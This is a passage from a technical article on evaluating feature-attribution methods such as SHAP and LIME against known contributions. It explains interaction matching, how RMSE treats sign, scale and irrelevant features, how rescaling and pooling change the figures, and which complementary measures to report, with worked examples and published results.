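$$\hat{C}_i = \phi_i + \mathrm{E}[C_i],$$

with the expected value taken over the same background data that SHAP used. For the linear example, this is the step that added (3, −2, 2). Subtracting the expected values from the known scores would give the same RMSE.

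A linear model is a good test of all these conversions because any remaining error must come from them or from the code. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes a similar check. Its three methods (Integrated Gradients, SHAP and one other) are mathematically identical on a linear model, and it confirms that the correlation between their rankings is 1. RMSE is a stricter test. The contributions (6, −2, 4) and the Shapley values (3, 0, 2) put the features in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1 despite the difference in baseline.

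### Matching interactions with MatchEffects

Add a product to the example, so that

$$F(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2.$$

At the same input, the terms contribute 6, −2, 4 and 2 from a baseline of zero. The final contribution, 2, comes from $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly, but most attribution methods give no score for the pair because they score features one at a time. To handle this, Carmichael and Scheirer use an algorithm called MatchEffects, which finds the smallest groups of scores that can be compared.

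The algorithm starts by writing the model as a sum of effects, each using a subset of the features. Here the model's effects are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$, $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2\}$, while the attribution method's effects are only $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2\}$ and $\{x_3\}$. The algorithm then builds a graph with the model's effects as points on one side and the method's effects as points on the other. It draws a line between two points on opposite sides if they share a feature, so the model's $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is connected to the method's $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$.

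Next, it finds the graph's connected components, which are the sets of points that one can travel between along the lines. This graph has two, one for everything involving $x_1$ or $x_2$ and one for $x_3$. The final step adds up the contributions on each side of each component and compares the sums. (If both sides of a component contain exactly the same effects, the algorithm compares those effects individually.)

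The model's sums are 6 (from 6 − 2 + 2) and 4. Measured from zero, the exact Shapley values are (7, −1, 4), because each feature in the product gets half of the product's 2 points. Their sums are also 6 and 4, so the error is 0.

But replacing the first two scores with any two numbers that add up to 6 would also give an error of 0. For example, a method could swap them and report (−1, 7, 4). It would then credit $x_2$ with raising the output by 7 when the feature lowers it, and its feature-by-feature RMSE against the Shapley values would be 6.53.

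The more the model's interactions overlap, the less the comparison can detect. If $x_2$ also interacted with $x_3$, all three features would form one component, and any attribution with the right total would have an error of zero. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that most deep networks would make the test trivial in this way. They also report the mean-average-IoU, which measures how much detail a comparison has kept. For each line in the graph, they divide the number of features the two effects share by the number that appear in either, then average these ratios within each component and across components.

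In the example, the first component has ratios of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75, and the second has a ratio of 1, so the overall figure is 0.875. The swapped list also gets 0.875, because the calculation uses the grouping of the features, not their scores. A high figure therefore doesn't rule out hidden errors, though a low one is a warning that there could be some.

### What Carmichael and Scheirer found

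Their 2023 study applied these corrections to LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods: partial dependence, which averages the model's output at each value of one feature; MAPLE, which fits a local linear model to cases that a random forest treats as similar; and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependence between features.

They first generated 2,000 synthetic models from random combinations of operations such as squares, logarithms and products, with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. The methods' scores moved further from the known ones as the models gained more features and more interactions, and as each interaction involved more features. SHAP was the closest overall. The ranking of LIME and MAPLE depended on the measure. One did better on cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two lists of scores, and the other did better on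 Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the scores. An earlier version of the study, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), says that whether direction or size matters more depends on the application.

They also trained models on four real datasets: Boston house prices, COMPAS, FICO's home equity credit lines and small images of handwritten digits (MNIST). Some were generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves. The others were neural networks with the same additive structure, so they could still read off each effect's contribution. The table gives the average cosine distance from the known contributions, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

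| Dataset | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston | Network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS | Network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO | Network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
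| MNIST | Network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's distances run from 0.000 to 0.049 and LIME's from 0.062 to 0.949. (The dashes mark datasets with categorical features, which the study's version of SHAPR couldn't handle.)

For single features, Carmichael and Scheirer computed an RMSE across cases and divided it by the interquartile range of the contributions. One feature in the Boston data derives from the proportion of Black residents in a town. For the network's use of this feature, the normalised error was 0.129 for SHAP, 1.68 for SHAPR, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. MAPLE missed the effect altogether, which would be a serious problem for anyone auditing the model for discrimination. In the worst explanations of the digit classifier, every method, including SHAP, gave at least a few contributions the wrong sign, which the averages don't show.

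A method's scores should add up to roughly the model's output, so Carmichael and Scheirer also treated each sum as a prediction of that output and checked whether methods with more accurate sums had more accurate scores. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.200 to 1.000 across the seven models. These figures are rough because each model had only four or five methods to compare. The paper also says in one place that the correlation uses cosine similarity and in another that it uses cosine distance, which would reverse its sign. Even so, the figures don't support treating an accurate sum as evidence of accurate scores. For example, the swapped list (−1, 7, 4) adds up to the correct output of 10 despite its errors.

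SHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks, because exact SHAP values match these known scores by construction. If a model has no interactions, switching on feature $i$ changes the output by $C_i - \mathrm{E}[C_i]$ in every order, so that is its Shapley value. Adding back $\mathrm{E}[C_i]$ gives $C_i$ exactly. Interactions make no difference once MatchEffects has grouped the scores. The features in one component don't affect the others, so their exact Shapley values must add up to the component's whole contribution minus its expected value. (This holds for the interventional version of Shapley values.)

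The errors that SHAP did have must therefore come from estimation. Besides the sampling of subsets, a likely source is the clustered summary of the background data that the study gave KernelSHAP, whose average can differ from the full data's for curved effects. For one of the generated models,

$$\frac{x_4}{x_1} + \log(x_1x_4) + e^{x_4} + x_1,$$

SHAP had an average cosine distance of 0.492, and its error grew steeply as one of the features approached zero. The way Shapley values split credit between $x_1$ and $x_4$ can't be the cause, because the comparison adds their scores together.

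Other methods had no such guarantee. LIME's corrected scores don't equal the known contributions when an effect is curved, which may be partly why it did so much worse on the GAMs. Partial dependence may have kept the wrong offset. For the linear model at the start of this section, partial dependence gives scores of (6, 3, 5), and subtracting the average output of 3 from each gives the Shapley values. Carmichael and Scheirer describe corrections for the other four methods but not for this one. So the table ranks the methods partly by how well they work and partly by how closely their definitions, after correction, match the known scores. According to the 2021 version of the study, the test can identify poor methods, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is faithful for all models.

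Another problem with the synthetic results is that the methods didn't all explain the same models. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of them, partial dependence for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME often failed because it changed the inputs to values for which the model had no valid output, for example where the model would have to take the logarithm of a negative number. Its average error seemed to fall as the number of features rose only because the larger models it could explain were the simpler ones. Carmichael and Scheirer reasonably count a failure to explain a valid input as a limitation of the method, but failures should then appear as a separate figure beside the error. A fair comparison of LIME's and SHAP's errors would use only the models that both could explain.

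## Computing the error, and how it treats sign, scale and the number of features

Matching the units removes errors that have nothing to do with the model. The remaining RMSE can still combine different kinds of mistakes. An attribution may have the right proportions but be too large or too small overall, or it may be the right size overall but credit the wrong features.

### Size and direction

Write $\lVert a\rVert$ for the overall size of a list of scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Expanding the squared distance between the attribution and the known scores gives

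$$\lVert a-g\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\,a\cdot g.$$

The dot product $a\cdot g$ equals $\lVert a\rVert\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists when we picture them as arrows. Substituting this, then adding and subtracting $2\lVert a\rVert\lVert g\rVert$, gives

$$\lVert a-g\rVert^2 = \big(\lVert a\rVert-\lVert g\rVert\big)^2 + 2\lVert a\rVert\lVert g\rVert(1-\cos\theta).$$

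The size term, on the left of the plus sign, is zero when the two lists have the same overall size. The direction term, on the right, is zero when the two lists' scores are in the same proportions and have the same signs. Dividing the sum of the two terms by $d$ and taking the square root gives the RMSE.

Suppose the known contributions are $g = (4, -2, 1, 0)$, with an overall size of $\sqrt{21}$, or 4.583. The table compares five attributions with them.

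| Attribution | Scores | Size term | Direction term | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size | (2, −1, 0.5, 0) | 5.25 | 0 | 1.146 |
| One wrong sign | (4, −2, −1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1.000 |
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 21 | 0 | 2.291 |
| Triple | (12, −6, 3, 0) | 84 | 0 | 4.583 |
| Reversed | (−4, 2, −1, 0) | 0 | 84 | 4.583 |

The list with a wrong sign has the lowest error. Flipping the sign of feature $i$ adds $4g_i^2$ to the squared distance, while halving every score adds $\lVert g\rVert^2/4$. A flip therefore adds less error than halving whenever $|g_i|$ is smaller than $\lVert g\rVert/4$, which is 1.146 here. Flipping the largest score instead would give an RMSE of 4. A bank that has to give applicants reasons for a refusal might well prefer the half-size list, since telling someone that a factor hurt them when it helped is a worse mistake than understating every factor equally.

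The all-zero list gives no information about the features, yet its error is half that of the triple list, which has every sign, rank and ratio right. Multiplying the known scores by $c$ gives an RMSE of $2.291 \times |c-1|$, so the all-zero list has a lower error than any correctly proportioned list that is more than twice the right size.

The triple and reversed lists have the same RMSE, although one triples the true scores and the other flips their signs. Reporting the ratio $\lVert a\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$ alongside the error would distinguish them, because it is 3 for the triple list and 1 for the reversed one. A measure of direction, such as cosine similarity, would also distinguish them.

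Tuning an attribution method to minimise RMSE also tends to make its scores too small. The direction term has $\lVert a\rVert$ as a factor, so shrinking a list that points slightly the wrong way reduces that term. For a fixed angle below 90 degrees, the error is lowest when $\lVert a\rVert = \lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$. In the list with one wrong sign, $\cos\theta$ is 19/21, and multiplying all the scores by that fraction lowers the RMSE from 1.000 to 0.976, even though this makes two exactly correct scores wrong. At 90 degrees or more, the error is lowest when every score is zero.

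### Irrelevant features and extreme scores

If we add 96 features that the model ignores, and both the known scores and the attribution give each of them zero, the sum of squared differences stays the same. But $d$ rises from 4 to 100, so every RMSE falls by a factor of $\sqrt{25} = 5$. The reversed list now has an error of 0.917, lower than the 1.000 that a single wrong sign produced with four features.

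This dilution doesn't change how methods rank on one dataset, because $d$ is the same for all of them, but it means an RMSE from a dataset with 100 features can't be compared with one from a dataset with four. Mean absolute error is diluted even more, since the extra features would divide it by 25.

The format of an image can also lower the RMSE. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set the weights of an image classifier by hand and derived known scores from them. One version of the scores has a value for each pixel, and another has a value for each colour channel of each pixel. Both versions have the same number of non-zero scores, but the channel version has three times as many entries, so the same total squared error would give an RMSE 1.73 times smaller.

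Brandt and colleagues object that measures such as mean absolute error typically ignore the imbalance between contributing and non-contributing pixels. They score the contributing pixels separately and also separate positive contributions from negative ones, which revealed a gap that a single average over all the pixels would have hidden. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that suppresses negative signals as they pass back through the network, had a precision of 0.70 for positive pixels and 0.44 for negative ones. SmoothGrad had 0.70 and 0.47.

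A simpler correction is to divide the RMSE by the RMSE of the all-zero list. The $d$ cancels, leaving $\lVert a-g\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$. The five attributions have relative errors of 0.5, 0.436, 1, 2 and 2, with or without the 96 extra features, and any value above 1 is worse than the all-zero list. The correction still counts false scores on irrelevant features. If a method gets the original four scores exactly right but gives each of the other 96 features a score of 0.3, its RMSE is only 0.294, but its relative error is 0.641.

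Irrelevant features dilute the error, and a single large contribution can dominate it. If the first known score is changed from 4 to 40, an attribution of (36, −2, 1, 0) has an RMSE of 2, although it is only 10% too low on the first feature and exact on the others. An attribution of (40, 0, 0, 0) has a lower RMSE of 1.118, although it misses the second and third features. RMSE therefore ranks the two attributions in the wrong order for someone who wants to know whether the model uses the second feature at all.

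### Pooling over cases

Most comparisons cover many cases, and there are two common ways to combine them. One is to average the RMSEs of the individual cases. The other is to pool all the squared differences, average them and take the square root once. With $n$ cases that have the same number of features,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{RMSE}_k^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{RMSE}_k.$$

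The average of the per-case RMSEs equals the pooled RMSE only when every case has the same error. Suppose a method explains the scores of ten loan applicants, with an RMSE of 1 point for nine of them. The tenth has an unusually high score, with contributions ten times as large, so the same relative error gives an RMSE of 10. The average is 1.9, but the pooled RMSE is 3.30, and the tenth applicant accounts for 92% of the squared error. A second method with an RMSE of 2.5 for every applicant would have a higher average but a lower pooled RMSE.

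The average describes a typical applicant better, while the pooled figure suits a lender most worried about large errors in points. Converting each case to a relative error before averaging would stop the tenth applicant from dominating. But applicants whose contributions are all close to zero could then dominate, because their errors would be divided by a number close to zero.

*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) describes how a few numbers like these can mislead a developer. The paper's network learns to predict attributions quickly, which avoids computing each one from scratch. When some attributions are much larger than others, the network can appear to train well by matching the large ones and predicting roughly zero for the rest, even if it gets the order of the features wrong in most cases. This problem occurred with Banzhaf values, which are similar to Shapley values but give every subset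 of features equal weight.

Averaging the scores before computing an error is even riskier, because opposite signs cancel. A feature that adds 5 points for half the applicants and subtracts 5 for the other half has an average contribution of zero, just like a feature the model never uses. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* averages signed SHAP values over 2,000 examples, but it also reports the share of examples in which each feature's SHAP value has its more common sign. A share near one half suggests that the average describes few individual cases.

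Neither way of combining errors shows how bad the worst explanation is. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that in high-stakes applications the worst explanation limits a method's usefulness, so they plot it for each method. For the additive model of Boston house prices, the worst explanations from partial dependence, LIME and SHAPR all gave several effects the wrong sign. Reporting the largest error, or the 95th percentile, next to the pooled figure takes little extra work.

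### Rescaling the scores

Researchers often rescale both lists before comparing them, so that differences in overall size don't affect the error. The next table shows the RMSE of the same five attributions under several rescalings. The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Attribution | None | Equal size | Best fit | Best fit, no negative factor | Min–max | Absolute values |
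|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size | 1.146 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.146 |
| One wrong sign | 1.000 | 0.436 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.167 | 0 |
| All zeros | 2.291 | – | 2.291 | 2.291 | – | 2.291 |
| Triple | 4.583 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.583 |
| Reversed | 4.583 | 2 | 0 | 2.291 | 0.726 | 0 |

If we divide each list by its overall size, both lists have size 1, and the squared distance between them becomes $2(1-\cos\theta)$, which depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) reports this distance together with cosine similarity to check whether compressing a network changes its attributions. But for any single pair of attributions, each figure determines the other, so agreement between them isn't additional evidence.

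An RMSE computed after this scaling still has a factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so dilution remains. Dividing each list by its root mean square instead makes the mean squared error equal to $2(1-\cos\theta)$, whatever the number of features. The table uses this version, which *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) recommends because zero keeps its meaning of "no contribution". The standard deviation, a more common divisor, measures spread around the mean score, which has no particular meaning in an attribution. With the root-mean-square version, two unrelated lists whose scores average about zero should have a mean squared error near 2, which is a useful reference point.

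Dividing by the largest absolute score, as Brandt and colleagues do, also preserves signs, ratios and zero, but it makes every scaled score depend on the largest one. Suppose a method returns (8, −2, 1, 0) for our example, where only the first score is wrong, at double its true value. After scaling, the method's scores become (1, −0.25, 0.125, 0) and the known scores become (1, −0.5, 0.25, 0). The first score now looks correct, while the second and third, which were correct, look wrong. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* adds that the maximum is an unstable statistic. For random draws from a normal distribution, it keeps growing as the sample gets larger.

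**Best fit.** Another approach multiplies the attribution by whatever factor brings it closest to the known scores, which is

$$\beta = \frac{a\cdot g}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

The factor is 2 for the half-size list, 1/3 for the triple list and −1 for the reversed list. Multiplying the reversed list by −1 corrects every sign and reduces the error to zero. Replacing negative factors with zero prevents this and gives the reversed list the same error as the all-zero list.

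Some published software has the same loophole. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines infidelity as the expected squared difference between the output change an attribution predicts for a perturbation and the observed change. Captum has an option, off by default, to rescale the predictions before computing infidelity, while attribench and InterpretDL always rescale them. Captum's *Metrics* page gives the scaling factor as $\mathrm{E}[pq]/\mathrm{E}[p^2]$, where $p$ is the predicted change and $q$ is the observed one. Neither Captum's formula nor the other libraries' code restricts the factor's sign. Reversing the sign of every score in an attribution reverses the signs of both $p$ and the factor, so the rescaled infidelity stays the same.

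The three libraries also compute a new scaling factor for each case, so a method that doubled one applicant's contributions and halved another's would have no added error. A single non-negative factor for the whole dataset would still correct for an unknown unit, but this inconsistency would increase the error.

**Min–max scaling** subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so every list runs from 0 to 1. The known scores (4, −2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, 0.5, 0.333). The feature that lowers the output (−2) now scores zero, and the irrelevant feature (0) now scores a third of the maximum.

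Min–max scaling moves zero, so it also hides a constant added to every score. An attribution of (6, 0, 3, 2) is 2 too high throughout and has an RMSE of 2, but its error after min–max scaling is zero. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that multiplying all the scores by a constant preserves the ratios between them, so a measure can reasonably ignore it, but adding a constant changes the ratios and gives credit to features that had none.

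Min–max scaling can also change which method ranks first. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) tested it on image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object. One simulated predictor identified the right foreground pixels but gave them low confidence. It ranked last with a cutoff of 0.5 and first after min–max scaling of each image.

**Absolute values.** Some methods produce only positive scores, so researchers may drop the signs to make the methods comparable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on image networks, takes absolute values and then applies min–max scaling to assess where the relevance falls in the image. If we did the same before computing RMSE in our example, four of the five attributions, including the reversed one, would have an error of zero.

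On one tabular benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), the known scores are absolute values divided by their sum, so comparing attributions with them cannot detect a wrong sign. When some methods produce only unsigned scores, it is fairer to compare all methods on absolute values and then compare the signed methods separately.

Scaling the positive and negative scores separately keeps their signs but distorts the size of the positive scores relative to the negative ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) divides positive scores by the largest positive score and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. Our known scores would become (1, −1, 0.25, 0), and so would an attribution of (4, −0.2, 1, 0), which understates the negative contribution tenfold.

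**Interquartile range.** Dividing a feature's RMSE by the interquartile range of its contributions, as Carmichael and Scheirer do, makes it easier to compare features measured on different scales. This can fail when most of the known scores are zero. If a guarantor adds 12 points for 20% of applicants and nothing for the others, both quartiles are zero, so the range is zero and the division is impossible. If 30% of applicants have a guarantor, the range is 12. When some contributions are positive and others negative, the range can be zero even if almost half of them are non-zero, as long as fewer than a quarter are positive and fewer than a quarter are negative.

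Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, use a related statistic to measure how consistent attributions are. They divide the difference between the upper and lower quartiles by their sum, $(Q_3-Q_1)/(Q_3+Q_1)$. This is unsafe for signed contributions, because their quartiles often lie on opposite sides of zero and can cancel in the denominator. Quartiles of −3 and 3, for example, would make it zero.

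The choice of rescaling can determine a study's result. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) tested whether attributions from four models that match images with text could predict where people look. The study found no effects without normalisation, a consistent effect in all four models when it set negative scores to zero, and a consistent effect in three of the models when it shifted the lowest score to zero. The negative scores may have been uninformative for predicting gaze, as the paper suggests, but a reader who saw only one of these analyses would not know how much the result depended on the rescaling.

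### When the size should stay

If a method is meant to report contributions in the units of the output, it should get their sizes right. An applicant whose debt lowered their score by 10 points should not be told it lowered it by 30, and a rescaling that removes this difference would hide the mistake that matters to the applicant. Islam and colleagues, who predict flight take-off delays, point out that normalising or standardising in a regression task can easily break the link between the attributions and the output's original scale. In their setting a minute of delay costs about 100 euros, so a contribution of 12 minutes costs about 1,200 euros, but a relative importance of 0.4 has to be converted back to minutes before anyone can work out its cost.

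Size also matters when people compare cases. If debt lowered one applicant's score by 10 points and another's by 2, rescaling each list of attributions to the same overall size can make debt seem to have affected both applicants equally.

Rescaling is easier to justify for a method meant to show only relative importance, such as a heat map over an image. Where the correct conversion is known, as with LIME's standardised coefficients, applying it is better than fitting a scale factor, because a fitted factor would also hide real errors in size. Anyone who rescales should also report the unscaled RMSE. Software settings need the same care, because two people can use the same named measure and compute different things. For example, the infidelity measure in Quantus, another evaluation library, has separate switches for absolute values and normalisation, both off by default.

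### Control explanations and intervals

An RMSE of 1.146 means little without a comparison. Four simple controls provide one, as long as they go through the same rescaling and pooling as the real attributions.

The all-zero control has an RMSE of 2.291 in our example. A constant control gives every feature the same score. The known contributions add up to 3, so dividing that equally among the four features gives each a score of 0.75. The resulting RMSE is 2.165, slightly better than all zeros, although the constant control contains no information about which features matter.

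Another constant control uses one fixed list for every case, such as the average of the known scores over a separate set of cases. Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity, the amount an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and an explanation that never changes gets a perfect result. A fixed list will also have a low RMSE if the known scores hardly vary between cases. With OpenXAI's logistic regression, where every case has the same known scores, its error could be zero. A method that can't beat the fixed list hasn't shown that it explains individual predictions.

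The shuffled control randomly reassigns a method's own scores to different features, which preserves their sizes and signs. It also distinguishes the triple and reversed lists, which both had an RMSE of 4.583. The shuffled RMSE, pooled over all 24 possible orders, is 7.01 for the triple list and 3.41 for the reversed list. The triple list does much better than its shuffles, so its scores are on the right features but are too large. The reversed list does worse than its shuffles. When most features are irrelevant, almost any method will beat a shuffle over all of them, so a second shuffle among only the relevant features is a harder test.

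The sign-flipped control reverses the sign of every score a method gives. For a perfect attribution in our example, this raises the RMSE from 0 to 4.583. If flipping the signs doesn't change the error, some step has probably erased them, such as taking absolute values or fitting a factor that can be negative.

Each figure also needs an interval. The bootstrap can provide one by repeatedly drawing a new sample of cases, with replacement, and recomputing the error each time. The draws should take whole cases, because the scores within one case are related. For the ten applicants above, about 35% of the new samples would leave out the applicant with the large error and give a pooled RMSE of 1. All the others would give at least 3.30. An interval that wide would alert the reader that the figure of 3.30 depends on one person. When two methods explain the same cases, the interval should be for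 the difference between their errors, since some cases are harder for both.

Bootstrapping the cases for one trained model doesn't account for randomness in the data, the model's training or the attribution method. *AGOP-IxG* repeats its artificial benchmarks with four random seeds, generating a new dataset, model and set of attributions for each. Four runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but they include variation from all three sources.

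Differences between types of model can be even larger. *Does Explainability Transfer?* evaluates every measure on 1,000 images and tests whether the differences between methods are statistically significant. Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's internal features, ranked first on three kinds of network and last on a fourth. A narrow interval from 1,000 images on any one network would not have shown how Grad-CAM ranked on the others.

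## Choosing other measures to report beside RMSE

In the running example, the half-size attribution and the one with a wrong sign have similar RMSEs (1.146 and 1.000), although the half-size attribution has every sign and ratio right. A second measure can distinguish them. The table gives six candidate measures for the same five attributions of $g = (4, -2, 1, 0)$, with a dash for undefined values. Sign agreement is the share of the three contributing features whose sign is right. Top-2 overlap is the share of the two contributions largest in absolute value that are also in the attribution's top two.

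| Attribution | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Spearman, absolute values | Sign agreement | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wrong sign | 0.905 | 0.925 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| All zeros | – | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| Triple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The half-size and triple lists have identical rows, so none of these measures can replace RMSE when the claim is about amounts.

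### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity is the $\cos\theta$ from the split of the error into size and direction:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot g}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity fits claims about relative contributions, such as "debt counted twice as much as income, in the opposite direction". Because it ignores the overall size of the scores, it can rank attribution methods differently from a distance measure, as happened with LIME and MAPLE on Carmichael and Scheirer's synthetic models.

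Like RMSE, cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest scores. If the known scores are (40, −2, 1, 0), an attribution of (40, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with them, even though it misses two of the three contributing features.

An all-zero list has no direction, so its cosine is undefined. Brandt and colleagues avoided this by setting the corner pixel of any all-zero map to $10^{-9}$. That can be risky, because in the running example, changing the first zero to $10^{-9}$ would produce a cosine of 0.873 from a list whose other entries are all zero. Counting the undefined cases and reporting them separately is safer.

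Pearson correlation subtracts each list's mean and then takes the cosine:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(g_i-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. The attribution (6, 0, 3, 2), in which every score is 2 too high, has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the known scores but a cosine of 0.842. Cosine is therefore better within one case, where zero means "no contribution". Pearson is more useful for comparing a single feature's scores across many cases, where a constant shift may only reflect a different baseline.

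### Spearman correlation and a published example

Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two lists. The wrong sign in our example makes the third and fourth features swap places, so the sum is 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

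Ranking signed scores from highest to lowest puts strongly negative features last. In $g$, the feature that contributes −2 has the second-largest effect but ranks below the one that contributes nothing. A method that returned (4, −0.1, 1, 0) would understate that feature's effect by a factor of 20 and still have a Spearman correlation of 1. Ranking by absolute value lowers the correlation to 0.8, but it ignores signs, so the reversed list scores 1 in that column of the table. If the claim is about importance regardless of sign, we can rank by absolute value and report sign agreement beside it.

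Ties cause a different problem. Suppose we again add 96 irrelevant features, and a method gets the three real contributions exactly right but gives the other 97 features tiny, unequal scores, none larger than a millionth. Those 97 features are tied in the known scores but not in the attribution. The Spearman correlation is then only 0.30, in whatever order the attribution ranks them, although the RMSE is practically zero. Rounding negligible scores to zero before ranking avoids this.

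Akhavan Rahnama recommends rank measures for tabular data because people usually see features listed from most to least important. Ranks also make it possible to compare methods such as SHAP and permutation importance, which produce very different kinds of score. But Spearman correlation penalises a swap at the bottom of the list as much as one at the top, so a measure limited to the top few features would fit the argument better.

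The same paper gives an example meant to show that the choice of measure can change which attribution ranks best. It compares two attributions against the known scores (0.32, 0.2, 0.42). The table gives recalculated figures and adds a third attribution.

| Attribution | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) | 0.179 | 0.99 | 1 |
| (0.21, 0.3, 0.12) | 0.335 | 0.82 | −1 |
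| (0.32, 0.2, 0.31) | 0.110 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Spearman correlation, Euclidean similarity and cosine similarity all favour (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) over (0.21, 0.3, 0.12), but Akhavan Rahnama concludes that the last two favour (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). The paper prints the Euclidean distance for (0.21, 0.3, 0.12) as 0.28 instead of 0.335, and it labels the distances as similarities. Reading a larger distance as a greater similarity would explain the Euclidean conclusion but not the cosine one, because the printed cosines (0.99 and 0.81) already favour (0.21, 0.1, 0.32).

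The general point still holds despite the mistake. The added attribution has the smallest distance because it gets two scores exactly right, but its one error swaps the top two features and halves the Spearman correlation.

### Sign agreement, top-k overlap and masks

Sign agreement supports claims such as "debt lowered the score". It ignores size, so (0.1, −50, 3, 0) would get a perfect result in our example. It also needs a rule for zeros, because methods that rely on sampling rarely give an irrelevant feature a score of exactly zero, and a strict rule would count that noise as a wrong sign. The table avoids this problem by leaving out features with a known score of zero.

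Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ most important features that the two lists have in common. It doesn't measure how well the lists agree on the order or size of those features' scores. With $d$ features, random guessing gives an expected overlap of $k/d$, so 0.5 is no better than guessing for the top two of four features but a strong result for the top two of 100. When $k = d$, every attribution gets 1.

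*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes several of these measures in its public benchmark. Feature agreement is top-k overlap. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The benchmark also reports Spearman correlation and the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists. Here are three of the measures for a logistic regression on FICO's home equity data, averaged over 1,000 cases.

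| Method | Spearman | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient × input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.046 |

SHAP has lower rank agreement than random scores. We would expect low figures from SHAP and gradient × input, because they compute contributions and the known scores were the regression's coefficients, although Agarwal and colleagues suggest that results like these help to identify the limitations of explanation methods. Integrated Gradients normally computes contributions too, so its perfect result suggests that the benchmark didn't do the final step of multiplying by the distance from the baseline.

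Some benchmarks supply only a mask, which marks the features that matter but not how much each one matters. Precision is the share of the selected features that are inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the attribution selects. If the mask consists of the first three features, an attribution of (40, 0, 0, 0) has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third. Both figures depend on the cutoff for selecting a feature, and neither measures the sizes or signs of the scores inside the mask.

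On the hand-built image classifier of Brandt and colleagues, seven of the fourteen methods had a mean absolute error of 0.00 to two decimal places, although their cosines ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. The sign-separated scores show more. For the $n_+$ pixels with positive known scores, one of these measures is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,g_i>0}\min\big(|a_i-g_i|,\,1\big).$$

(They call this completeness, but it has nothing to do with whether contributions sum to the change in output.)

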